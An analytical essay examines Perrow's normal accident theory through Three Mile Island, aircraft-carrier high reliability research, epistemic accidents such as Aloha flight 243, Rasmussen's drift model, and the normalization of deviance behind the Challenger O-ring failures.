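The reactor at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 heated water in a closed circuit, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where it heated the water in a second circuit, called feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the *pressurizer* kept the pressure in the reactor's circuit steady with a cushion of steam, and a relief valve could open if the pressure rose too high. A reactor's core keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so without enough water it can melt.

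Perrow thinks the accident probably began in the second circuit, when a faulty valve let water into the equipment that cleaned the feedwater. The feedwater stopped flowing and the turbine shut down. The operators could see the shutdown and had reason to think it routine, since the same equipment had been involved in two earlier shutdowns. But they had little time, because the steam generators in this Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two designs from other firms.

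An emergency supply should have replaced the feedwater, but someone had closed two of its valves for a routine test and not reopened them. The operators had no particular reason to check those two valves. The plant had one or two thousand, far too many to check on every shift, and staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time. Perrow calls the failure to reopen the valves the most blatant operator error of the accident, though reportedly not an important cause of the damage.

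With less heat leaving the reactor's circuit, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. Valves of this kind had failed at least eleven times at other plants and once before at this one. The operators could therefore know that the valve might stick, but they could not tell from these earlier failures that it had stuck this time.

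The control room indicator showed the valve as closed although it was open. The plant had installed the indicator after the valve's earlier failure, but it showed only whether the controls had sent a command to open or close the valve, and they had commanded it to close. (NORAD had the same problem, since its staff knew what they had instructed their equipment to send but had no monitor showing what it actually sent.) The operators could also check the temperature of the drain pipe beyond the valve, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks, so a hot pipe proved little. They read 230 degrees from a display. The computer printout gave 285, which would have led them to act differently, but the printer had jammed, and at one point the printout was an hour and a half behind. Perrow suspects that they misread the display because the higher figure did not fit what they thought was happening.

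Emergency pumps then started automatically and forced water into the reactor's circuit at high pressure. The operators saw the level in the pressurizer rising, although the pressure in the core was low. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. Their other readings made the core appear covered, but these were misleading because some of its water had turned to steam. The operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that could damage the system, so they cut the emergency water to about half. By all accounts, this was the most serious error of the day. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox agreed in testimony that operators have to make this decision before they can know that it is wrong.

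The leak continued for about two hours, until someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening. By then so many alarms had gone off that the operators had silenced some. They kept trying to explain the problem in terms of ones they had met before. One supervisor recalled that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". When the instruments recorded a sudden spike in pressure, the operators reasonably blamed a faulty instrument, since some were faulty. More than half of the core melted. The plant came close to a disastrous release, but most of the radioactivity stayed inside.

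### Why Perrow calls it a system accident

Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them, but together they produced a situation that no procedure described. The closed valves mattered because the feedwater had stopped, the stuck valve drained the reactor's circuit, and the indicator hid the leak from the operators deciding how much water the core needed. The accident was a system accident by his definition because several failures interacted, nobody at the plant had anticipated how, and the operators could not make sense of it in the short time that tight coupling allowed.

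Others classified the Three Mile Island accident differently. Babcock & Wilcox argued that only the relief valve had failed and that the accident would have been trivial if the operators had followed correct procedures. The President's commission spread the blame widely but put most of it on the operators. The Essex Corporation, which studied the accident for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traced the operators' errors to poor equipment design, presentation of information, emergency procedures and training.

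The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, was right that the core would probably have survived if the operators had left the emergency water on. It then sent out new instructions that favoured keeping the water on, but these proved dangerous when staff at another plant followed them several months later, and the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones. This supports Perrow, because the right response depended on the kind of accident, and the operators at Three Mile Island could not tell which kind they had.

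Perrow's case is weaker when he plays down sloppiness as a cause. He later wrote that in the purest kind of system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. Yet the plant had run for weeks with a leaking relief valve, a burst disc on a waste tank and a pump awaiting repair. Perrow replied that such conditions are ordinary in industry, citing ammonia plants, which averaged ten or eleven shutdowns a year and a fire every eleven months. This is a fair defence of the staff, but it doesn't show that better maintenance would have made no difference. His claim that the sequence was unforeseeable is also disputable, because an engineer elsewhere had described much of it in advance.

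### Disasters that are not normal accidents

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam's spillway is too small, the owner ignores the warning, and a flood destroys the dam and kills a thousand people downstream. This is not a normal accident, because everyone concerned understood the danger and the disaster followed the expected course. The owner could have prevented it by building a bigger spillway, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of complex systems.

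Perrow applied this test strictly, excluding even famous accidents. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the oil tanker Exxon Valdez had perfectly confirmed his warnings. A year later, Perrow wrote that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, clearly avoidable mistakes in every case. He estimated that the chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He had also classed the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy as a component failure accident, because the company knew the danger.

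However, a system accident can have a single starting point. The fire on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* began with one scrape against a wreck, but it spread by a route that nobody had imagined.

A rail accident at Åsta in Norway is harder to classify. The line had a single track, no automatic system to stop a train that passed a red signal, and no effective way for controllers to contact the crew, so one error was enough to cause a catastrophe. SINTEF concludes that it was not a clear-cut system accident, because a similar accident had happened in 1975 and several people had warned of another. This use of the definition is sensible, but it leaves open how many people must have foreseen a sequence, and how clearly, before it counts as anticipated. If one ignored memo is enough, Three Mile Island may not be a clear-cut system accident either.

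### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

Perrow did not think better management could solve the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because trouble spreads fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. A complex system needs operators who are free to use their own judgement, because only they are close enough to understand a surprise. He thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for one organisation to do both.

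He therefore sorted dangerous technologies into three groups, which society should abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve, based on how great a catastrophe they could cause and how costly it would be to do without them. He wanted to abandon large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons, among others. Civil aviation is an example of a technology to tolerate and improve, since a crash kills a limited number of people and, as Perrow acknowledged, the accident rate has fallen.

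These measures do not depend directly on the chart. A dam can drown thousands in an accident that is not normal in Perrow's sense, and in 1981 he also argued against huge dams because he thought it was cheaper and safer to let rivers occasionally flood thinly settled land. His case against nuclear power also relied on the alternatives. Nuclear plants produced about 12% of American electricity, and he pointed out that other power stations had more than twice that much capacity idle outside peak demand. But much of that capacity was in plants that burned coal, oil or gas, and air pollution kills people even without an accident, so the alternatives were less safe than this comparison suggests.

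Judging a technology by its potential for catastrophe means giving less weight to its safety record. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires the right wind or a spark, people nearby, no warning and a poor emergency response. If these four conditions were independent and each held a third of the time, only one release in 81 would become a catastrophe. An industry would then have about an 81% chance of getting through 17 releases without one, and it could easily mistake that luck for safety.

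By 2001 Perrow was recommending several measures short of abandoning a technology. Governments could make companies pay the full cost of their accidents, which would give them a reason to avoid risk. Companies could build smaller plants and put them farther from cities. They could also loosen the coupling between parts, for example by moving spent nuclear fuel pools away from the top of the reactor, where one power failure could endanger both.

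Perrow had also become less pessimistic about how failures spread between systems. Many people had feared that old computers would misread the year 2000 and bring down power grids, banks and transport together. Some computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He saw little reason to change his recommendations, because they mostly concern single plants, whose parts have fixed connections even if the plant is only loosely connected to others.

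## The argument that some accidents are inevitable

Perrow's advice to abandon some technologies makes sense only if neither better engineering nor better management could make them safe enough. His argument for this has five premises:

1. Parts will fail, however carefully people design and maintain them.
2. In an interactively complex system, nobody can foresee every combination of failures.
3. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can understand it and recover.
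4. Complexity calls for decentralised control and tight coupling for centralised control, and no organisation can have both.
5. Adding safety devices makes a system more complex.

Perrow concludes that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident. Failures that interact unexpectedly and spread quickly are enough to cause one. The premises about control and safety devices rule out two obvious remedies, better organisation and more safety devices. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, observes that few disaster researchers reject the logic of this argument. The disagreement is mostly about how many accidents it explains and whether it is useful.

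### Parts will fail

Downer points out that engineers could have designed a near-perfect, ten-million-dollar valve that would have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but they could not have made every other component as reliable.

However, a failed part is not always dangerous. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that a system with unreliable parts can be safe if no failure puts it in a hazardous state. A railway signal that turns red whenever it loses power may fail every week without ever causing a collision. Perrow replies that failures harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination, so the argument depends on whether people can foresee the combinations.

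### Combinations that nobody foresees

Downer argues that a system with millions of parts allows billions of unexpected interactions, so a billion-to-one coincidence is almost bound to happen somewhere. Suppose a plant has a billion harmful combinations of failures, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs that year is about 63%, although nobody could predict which. But if only a thousand of those combinations can do serious harm, the chance of serious harm that year is only about one in a million. Nobody knows how many dangerous combinations a real plant has, so this reasoning shows that surprises are possible but not that they are likely.

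The main objection is that most disasters give warning. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner found that people had ignored clear signs of danger before each of the disasters he studied. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) similarly argues that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain Perrow's main example, and that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

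The best evidence for this view comes from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant lost the feedwater to its steam generators. The pressure in the reactor's circuit rose, and the relief valve opened and stayed open after the pressure fell. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, says in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014) that the event started almost exactly like the later accident. According to the commentator Jack Devanney, the reactors at the two plants were nearly identical, and both came from Babcock & Wilcox. Operators at Three Mile Island who knew what had happened at Davis-Besse would have had good reason to suspect the valve.

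In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow generally replies to such cases that warnings are much easier to recognise afterwards. Investigators find that conditions A and B were present before an accident and blame them, but nobody checks how many plants had A and B without an accident. He also describes a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, less than a year after the company's disaster at Bhopal. Federal safety inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the release, but they returned afterwards, called it an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

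This reply is good when the warnings are vague, as when hundreds of plants have an overdue repair and only one has an accident. It is much weaker for Three Mile Island, because Davis-Besse had almost the same reactor and the same stuck valve. Downer writes that the exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island might never recur even if the plant ran for ten thousand years, but a large part of it had already happened elsewhere. Hopkins is therefore probably right that better communication could have prevented the accident. Perrow has other examples, including several near-accidents at nuclear plants, but without his main one it is harder to believe that normal accidents are an important category.

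### When the engineers' knowledge is wrong

Downer argues that some accidents are unforeseeable even without a strange combination of failures. He calls them *epistemic accidents*, and they happen when engineers rely on a justified belief that turns out to be false.

His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. The designers had expected the metal skin to tear sometimes. They had divided it into panels about ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect a crack, so that a torn panel would flap open and release the pressure safely. The design could tolerate cracks up to 40 inches long.

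Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around rivet holes as the metal aged, but they believed no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined into one crack more than 40 inches long.

Boeing engineers had tested the fuselage by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its planned life, without producing a major crack. But the section was new, dry and properly glued, whereas the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, had poorly bonded metal sheets, and had flown for years in warm, salty air that got between the sheets and corroded them.

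In Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident, a kind he considers preventable. If Downer is right, even a simple system can have an unavoidable accident, and the risk depends on how new the design is as well as how complex it is. Unlike normal accidents, epistemic accidents are likely to recur until someone finds the cause. In 1954, a de Havilland Comet airliner crashed into the sea because of metal fatigue, and a second Comet crashed from the same cause within four months. Investigators then recovered wreckage and found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows. Airliners have had rounded windows since.

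The Aloha accident may have been foreseeable. Investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, though Aloha replied that it had followed all the relevant rules. The industry also knew that flaws in some early 737s made their skin crack. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but it was properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii. Engineers could have thought of testing a badly bonded one from a salty climate, though it would have been expensive. Downer's general point is still sound, because engineers cannot test every combination of age, weather and manufacturing defect, and they choose what to test using beliefs that may themselves be wrong.

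### Time to recover

Perrow treats tight coupling largely as a property of certain technologies, but engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control would be tightly coupled if aircraft flew close together. Leveson and colleagues explain that its designers instead divided the sky into sectors, limited how aircraft cross from one sector to another, and required enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

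Reactors also differ in this respect. The steam generators in two rival designs took much longer to boil dry than those at Three Mile Island. Perrow himself notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. He says the American design came from a smaller naval reactor, which the power industry enlarged to an unsafe scale to save money.

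Loose coupling usually costs money. A factory could put a tank between two stages of a process so that the second stage can run for an hour after the first one stops, but the tank takes up space and the material in it earns nothing. Leveson and colleagues agree that efficiency is an important reason why engineers don't make every system loosely coupled. An accident caused by tight coupling is therefore inevitable only if the owners keep the cheaper, tightly coupled design. This weakens Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable more than it weakens his policy, since he also called for dangerous systems to be redesigned.

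### Central and local control

A well-known challenge to the premise that no organisation can be both centralised and decentralised comes from research on aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe flight operations on two US Navy carriers, which they followed through training and across the Pacific. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley, also studied air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. All three became known as *high reliability organisations* because they did dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents.

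An aircraft carrier seems an unpromising place for safe work. Jets take off and land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so, and many of them are about twenty years old. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy with strict discipline, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop all flying on seeing a serious danger, without first asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong, and officers often publicly congratulate one who is right. Officers from different units plan the next day's flights mostly by arguing and negotiating, and appeal to a superior only when they cannot agree.

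One senior officer described these arrangements as overlays on the formal hierarchy, and many officers move between them several times a day. *Organizing for Reliability*, a retrospective on this research, also mentions separate authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency periods. According to the APSF (2003), an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, decisions in such organisations move down to the lowest level that can carry them out. An organisation whose structure can change with the situation does not have to choose one form of control for everything.

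Carrier crews combined this flexibility with constant checking. A cable catches each landing jet, and crews must first set four separate engines for the jet's weight and speed so that the cable stops it safely. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as the settings are read out. By April 1987, the *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such errors was probably no more than about three per million settings. Experienced crew members thought perhaps six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million. Crews did not document the errors that somebody caught in time, so nobody knows how often the checks saved an aircraft.

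Air traffic control is a weaker challenge to Perrow because it is loosely coupled. Rochlin and colleagues say in a note that controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of safe operation, for example by keeping aircraft five miles apart. Rochlin and colleagues thought aircraft carriers operated much closer to those limits. Leveson and colleagues reply that carriers also have slack, at least in peacetime, because crews can delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather.

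The sailors' authority is also limited. They can stop a landing, which is nearly always safe when there is little other traffic, but they cannot order a risky one. At a busy airport, even abandoning a landing can be dangerous. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who did this and came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The operators at Three Mile Island had no simple way to stop, because a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. More authority would not have helped them choose between adding more water and adding less, because they did not know which was safer.

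The studies also looked only at organisations that were already safe. If half of all organisations let junior staff stop work, and this makes no difference to safety, about half of the safe ones will have the rule too, so researchers who visit only those cannot tell whether it helps. The organisations studied also had unusually good technical knowledge, stable technology and, in most cases, safety as a main goal. The organisational theorist Karl Weick and his colleagues later recommended habits such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations. These may well be good habits, but the evidence from aircraft carriers does not establish that they would make a nuclear plant safe.

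High reliability also takes time and money to maintain. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to the crew and equipment. They suggest that a demanding exercise may have contributed to the *Enterprise* running aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine central and local control is too strong, but a company that cuts staff and training is unlikely to combine them well.

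### More safety devices

Safety devices can make matters worse. The misleading indicator at Three Mile Island had been added after an earlier valve failure. Managers approved the space shuttle Challenger's launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup seals on its booster rockets to hold if a main seal failed. The main seal's failure caused the backup to fail too. Downer (2009) adds in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' reliance on redundancy makes their predictions of a system's safety imperfect.

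But engineers can also improve safety without adding devices. They can replace a toxic chemical with a harmless one, remove an unnecessary connection, or shape two plugs so that nobody can confuse them. These changes can make a system simpler. Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy and added protection among the least effective and most expensive approaches. Perrow's premise is therefore most convincing for an existing plant, where adding an alarm may cost thousands of dollars and rebuilding the process millions.

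### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high reliability theory by applying both to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. In Perrow's summary, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Groups within the military protected their own interests, training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lessons. Pressure to get things done and what Perrow calls "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan also emphasised *bounded rationality* as a cause of accidents, meaning the limits on how much people can know and work out when they make decisions.

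However, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could show either how lucky the country was or how well its safeguards worked. Counting the near misses does not settle the question. Suppose there were 30, each with the same independent chance *q* of ending in a detonation. The probability of no detonation is then (1 − *q*)³⁰, which is above 5% as long as *q* is below about 0.095. The record is therefore compatible with any chance from practically zero to nearly one in ten per near miss.

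Sagan's evidence about learning is more useful than this count, because the two theories predict different things about learning. High reliability theory predicts that near misses in these organisations should lead to better procedures. Sagan found that they often did not, which is evidence against the theory even though no weapon went off. This finding does not show how likely a detonation was.

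Leveson and colleagues think both sides confuse reliability with safety, although the two can conflict. A carrier could reduce its accident rate by letting only its best pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but it would then train the others poorly. High reliability theorists treat the two as equivalent, and Perrow defines an accident as a kind of failure, although accidents can happen when every part works as specified. The criticism applies better to the carrier research than to Perrow, who counts designs and procedures as components. As an example of a reliable but unsafe system, Leveson and colleagues cite reactors of the Chernobyl type, which had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. That figure did not come from operating records, and it may have been wrong.

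### What would count against the theory

It is difficult to say what would refute Perrow's argument. If a nuclear plant runs for fifty years without a normal accident, he can reasonably say that such accidents are rare, and if it has an accident after someone breaks a rule, he can reasonably call that a component failure accident. Researchers also disagree about which accidents count as normal accidents. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Bhopal and Chernobyl met Perrow's criteria for complexity and coupling, but Perrow later said that neither was a system accident.

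Perrow admitted to a related problem in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote. He might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents. If so, the systems he charted as complex and tightly coupled would unsurprisingly have had the accidents he expected. He suggested testing the theory on systems outside his book, using more rigorous concepts.

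Leveson and colleagues argue that the accident record contradicts Perrow's chart. Airliners and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner but have few accidents, while mining and manufacturing are outside it and have many. This objection is partly mistaken. Their examples of dangerous manufacturing are oil refineries and chemical plants, but Perrow puts chemical plants in the dangerous corner. He also expects mines to have many accidents, but of the ordinary kind. His theory predicts where accidents from unforeseen interactions will happen, not where accidents in general will be most common. The low accident rate of airliners is a better objection, although it could mean that airliners are less tightly coupled than he thought.

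A fair test of Perrow's theory would first measure the complexity and coupling of many plants, then have people who had not seen those measurements classify the plants' accidents. If accidents from unforeseen interactions were no more common in the complex, tightly coupled plants, Perrow would be wrong about what makes a system dangerous.

Frederick Wolf's research on American oil refineries comes closest to this. Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where they connect. From these he calculated an index of complexity, which estimates the greatest number of states the plant could be in. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. *Normal accident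 theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) analysed 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and looked at the resources available to each, which Wolf associated with coupling. The relationship between resources and accidental releases was statistically significant at *p* = 0.01, so if there were no real relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred such studies. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself.

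This gives Perrow modest support. The number of possible states rises steeply with size. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 combined states, and twenty have more than a million. A larger refinery also has more pipes that can leak, so this kind of complexity index could predict releases even if failures never interacted. The study also counted all accidental releases, not just those with an unforeseen cause. Because a *p*-value also does not measure the size of an effect, the word "validated" in the title is too strong.

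Sammarco tested part of the explanation, that complexity makes a system harder to understand. He had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system and then rate them. As complexity increased, people found the system less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of the 15 proposed measures of complexity correlated with these ratings. The result fits what happened to the operators at Three Mile Island, but a simulation of lighting controls provides only limited evidence about reactor accidents.

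### Eventually, and often enough to matter

The record of nuclear power is a rough check on the predicted rates. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three well-known accidents involving severe core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. Partial melts at small early reactors would add to this count. If every reactor had matched the 10,000-year figure for the Chernobyl design, the expected number of accidents would be about two, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time.

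Counting five damaged reactors instead of three accidents makes the prediction look worse, because at the predicted rate there would be only about a 5% chance of five or more. But that calculation treats the reactors as independent, and the three at Fukushima had a common cause. The record therefore does not clearly refute a rate of one in 10,000 years, though it would refute a claim of one in a million. It is also strong evidence against Perrow's 1981 forecast of one serious accident or near-accident per 25 years of reactor operation, which would mean about 800 by now. Near-accidents are much more common than core damage, but probably not common enough to account for the difference.

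At most one of these accidents, Three Mile Island, is a good candidate for a normal accident. Perrow excluded Chernobyl, and Fukushima looks more like a common-cause failure, since flooding disabled much of the backup power. One normal accident in 20,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about one in 3,600 reactor-years and one in 790,000. If Hopkins is right, there have been no normal accidents, and the data give only an upper limit on the rate.

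Over an unlimited number of trials, any fixed chance above zero makes an accident practically certain, but no industry runs forever. Suppose 400 reactors each run for 40 years:

| Chance of an accident per reactor-year | Chance of at least one accident in 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.6% |

Perrow's premises do not establish which row applies, because they could all be true of an industry that closes long before its first normal accident.

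How much the accident rate matters also depends on the harm an accident does. Perrow's chart puts universities among the complex systems, but a surprising failure in a university rarely kills anyone. A reactor accident might cost $500 billion. At one accident per million reactor-years, this adds an expected $500,000 a year to the cost of running each reactor, which is small for a plant that earns $400 million a year. At one per 10,000, it adds $50 million, or an eighth of the plant's revenue. Perrow would object that averages understate the harm of a catastrophe that ruins a whole region, which is a reason to demand a much lower rate. But to tell whether a particular plant meets that demand, its owner needs an estimate of its accident rate, not just the knowledge that the rate is above zero.

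## Drift towards danger, and accidents in which no part breaks

An estimate of a plant's accident rate can go out of date even if every machine stays the same, because its operators keep changing how they work. They drop a check that never finds anything, or run a process slightly faster than last year. According to one account, organisations drift towards danger through many such changes, each of which looks reasonable at the time. In a second account, the engineer Nancy Leveson treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

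### Work near an edge that nobody can see

The best-known model of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three edges. The firm goes bankrupt past the first edge, staff have more work than they will accept past the second, and they lose control of something dangerous past the third. Instructions can't settle every detail of a job, so people try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and these pressures push the variations away from the first two edges and towards the third.

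A firm knows when it is losing money, and overworked staff complain, but the limit of safe operation is harder to see. A hazardous plant has several layers of defence, and breaking one usually has no visible effect. Whether a shortcut is safe therefore depends on what other people have done to the other layers. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added heavy equipment, accepted overloaded trucks and too many passengers, moved the ship to a port with a different berth, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save time or money in one department, and none could easily see how the decisions would combine.

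A simple model shows why drift is hard to notice. Suppose working conditions vary daily around an average, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and an accident happens on any day they cross the safety edge. The margin is the distance from the average to the edge, in standard deviations.

| Margin | Chance of an accident on one day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 9,500 years |
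| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 86 years |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 6 weeks |

If a plant starts with a margin of 5 standard deviations and steadily loses one per decade, it has about a 97% chance of getting through the first decade without an accident, but about a 25% chance for the second. At the end of the first decade, its managers could point to a perfect record even though the daily risk had risen about a hundredfold.

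Rasmussen concludes that finding a culprit does little good. Accident reviews often blame human error for 70–80% of cases, but staff almost never follow instructions to the letter (civil servants can go on strike by doing so), so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule. Rasmussen argues that if an extra safety measure had prevented the mistake that set off an accident, another mistake would very likely have set it off later.

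Widening the safety margin may not help for long, because people tend to use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they continue. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let staff learn to cope near it. This is good advice where somebody can measure the distance to the boundary, as with the load line on a ship's hull. It is much harder to follow when the boundary depends on rare weather or on decisions in another company.

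### The seals on Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and named it *normalization of deviance*. A practice that breaks a safety norm gradually comes to count as normal because no disaster has followed, as Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

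Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments stacked on top of one another. Two rubber O-rings, 0.28 inches thick according to the official findings in the Los Angeles Times (1986), sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the presidential inquiry's report, traces how they came to accept that it did:

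| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | under pressure, the joint opened instead of closing | kept the basic design |
| November 1981 | gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | listed the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
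| February 1984 | two more primary rings had burned | accepted up to 0.090 inches of damage, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | on a cold day, gas got past the primary rings in two segment joints | accepted the risk |
| June 1985 | a primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had burned too | imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights |

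The standard had moved from no damage, to damage below a calculated maximum, to damage the calculation had not covered. In February 1985 Thiokol's position was that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

Some of these decisions were sensible on their own. Technicians pumped air into a joint to check that it was sealed, but the air blew holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could later jet through them and burn the primary ring. When NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, then to 88% after a second increase. NASA and Thiokol both knew that the test could contribute to the damage, but they kept the higher pressure because at a lower one the putty alone could hold the air in and hide a ring that did not seal.

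On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and Thiokol's tests suggested why cold might matter. Engineers squeezed a ring and then moved the metal away from it, as happens when a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

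Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed the advice while its engineers continued to object, according to the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. The shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had heard the concerns but decided not to pass them to the next level. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the discussion, according to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*. The air was 36°F when Challenger took off, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, and all seven astronauts died.

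The managers had looked at past temperatures that evening, but they compared only the flights with damaged rings. Those seven flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are added. The segment joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of the twenty should not count, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

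(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 1/253.

Damage was more common on cold flights even among flights whose segment joints had been leak-tested at the same pressure. This comparison matters because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure to its highest level, which could have explained the damage. In the Rogers Commission's list of flights, damage occurred at that pressure on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones, which would happen by chance only about once in 91 times. The managers therefore had good evidence that cold was dangerous, but they missed it because they left out the flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

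The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication for much of this. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or its six waivers, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known everything. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, summarises a harsher finding, that the managers below them knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's explanation fits these managers best, since they knew about the damage and had come to accept it.

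The people who could stop a flight came to see damage to the O-rings as normal more than the people who examined the rings did. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable" in 1977. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a failed joint could cost lives, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!"

### What a run of safe flights can show

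NASA's managers repeatedly cited earlier flights as evidence that the seals were safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

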